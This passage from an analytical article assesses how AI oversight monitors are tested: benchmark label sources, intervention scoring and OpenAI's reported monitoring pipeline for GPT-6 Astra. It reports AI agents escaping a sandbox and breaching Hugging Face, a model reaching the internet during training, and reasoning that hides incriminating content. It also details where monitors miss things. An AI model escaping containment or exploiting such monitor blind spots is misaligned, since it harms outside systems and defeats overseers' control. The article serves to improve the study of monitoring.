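Few published tests of AI monitors could support such a verdict, because most were built for a different purpose. They differ mainly in where their labels come from:

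| Design | Source of the label | Can it date the onset? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched good and bad examples | How the example was made, plus expert or public judgements | Not without further labelling |
| Changing the model's input | The change in the model's behaviour | Only the earliest possible time |
| Rating the reasoning | An AI model's opinion of the text | No |
| Replaying a real incident | The incident log | Yes, for events in the log |

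AutoMonitor-Bench uses the first design, pairing each of 1,505 bad examples with a good one. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Some of the apparent differences in skill could therefore be differences in how readily a model flags an example as bad.

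The source of the labels affects how to interpret the results. For harmful requests, the benchmark takes its good and bad responses from people's preferences between two answers. A preference shows which answer someone liked more, and both answers could be harmless. When the prompt asked monitors to quote their evidence, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised false alarms much more often. The benchmark's creators suggest that the prompt encourages monitors to over-interpret the text. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct detections of faults in the preferred answer, but confirming this would require new labels.

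For sycophancy, the label comes from comparing a model's answers with and without a misleading cue, but the monitor receives only the response given with the cue. Monitors missed many sycophantic answers and raised few false alarms. The cue's influence may leave no trace in the response. A monitor could then detect it only by solving the problem itself and finding that the model's wrong answer matches the cue.

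The paper acknowledges that the field lacks fully verifiable labels, and describes its yes-or-no format as a way to limit ambiguity. Monitors don't have to find where in a transcript the misbehaviour begins, so the scores can't support claims about timing.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which compares monitors in 24 environments, makes fuller use of changed inputs. In its intervention tests, researchers run the same questions with and without an outside influence, such as a hint, to find out what effect it has. A monitor then reads the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and judges whether the influence had an effect. Other tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task, or a property of the outcome. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of the paper's tests.

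An intervention such as adding a hint gives a causal label, which is stronger than an opinion about a transcript, but the label applies to a set of runs rather than to each run. A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps only interventions that change the output in at least 5% of cases. At that minimum, labelling every hinted run as influenced would be wrong up to 95% of the time.

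*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this, following the MonitorBench benchmark. Suppose a model passes a task 40% of the time without a hint and 90% with it. At least $(0.9 - 0.4)/0.9$, or 56%, of the passes with the hint must be due to it. The monitor's score is the share of all passes with the hint that it flags, divided by this minimum and capped at 1. A monitor that flags half of these passes therefore scores 0.9.

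A monitor that flags everything has a perfect sensitivity of 1. The usual remedy is to multiply sensitivity by specificity, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* does, which would give that monitor a score of 0 because its specificity is 0. Neither measure covers misbehaviour whose cause researchers can't switch on and off. The position of the hint shows only the earliest point at which its influence could have started.

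In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind's Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use an AI model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. This method needs no labels of misbehaviour. They checked the ratings by deliberately degrading some reasoning, and they found high scores for several leading models of the time. Developers can use such ratings as an early sign that the reasoning available to a monitor is becoming less readable or less complete. The ratings don't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor catches, and Emmons and colleagues present them as a complement to stress tests.

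### What developers report about their monitors

OpenAI has published much about its monitoring since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls this decrease "substantial".

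Given these two findings, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or a less sensitive monitor. Suppose that 1% of 54,000 tasks involved misbehaviour and the monitor raised no false alarms. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would raise 432 flags. That number would fall to 216 if either the misbehaviour rate or the sensitivity halved. OpenAI reports other tests in which Astra respected security boundaries better than Sol, so some real improvement is plausible, and a monitor that also reads actions may have lost less sensitivity than the chain-of-thought results suggest. But the overview gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor on either model, whereas Anthropic published both for its Claude Code classifier. Blind labels on a random sample of each model's tasks would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

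*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's distinction between ordinary tests and tests that give the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Good results on ordinary tests can't establish how a monitor would perform against deliberate evasion.

OpenAI has been clearer about which decision its alerts inform. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first surfacing a concern. This target measures only the speed of the later stages, so the system could meet it even if the first stage took ten hours to react to a problem.

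NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes those stages as OpenAI set them out on 29 October. Activation probes screen for trouble, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that the probes miss less. An AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer finds suspicious. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, which is the kind of sample needed to estimate how much they miss. If only the AI reviewer reads that sample, though, the estimate will leave out anything that both the probes and the reviewer miss.

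The most informative published test of timing is a replay of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's new system alerted about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The alert was therefore late if the goal was to contain the agents, but very early if it was to prevent the breach. These times are more trustworthy than most because the escape and the breach each have a definite place in the log.

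This replay, like OpenAI's earlier ones, tests a known failure and can't measure false alarms. A live incident in September is a better check on new cases. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one success, and there is no count of incidents the system may have missed.

OpenAI now wants to fit such evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a September post about reinforcement learning, it called them an "aspirational north star" and recommended live monitoring with high recall, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among its new processes. It also says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment,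 with a safety review between stages.

These statements describe a decision rule for alerts, a random check on the first screening stage, a replay with dated events and repeated testing as models change. To rely on the monitor in a safety case, OpenAI would also need to show the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates on cases not used to design it, labelled by reviewers who hadn't seen the alerts. If the safety case included a claim about containment, OpenAI would have to count the replayed alert as half an hour late.
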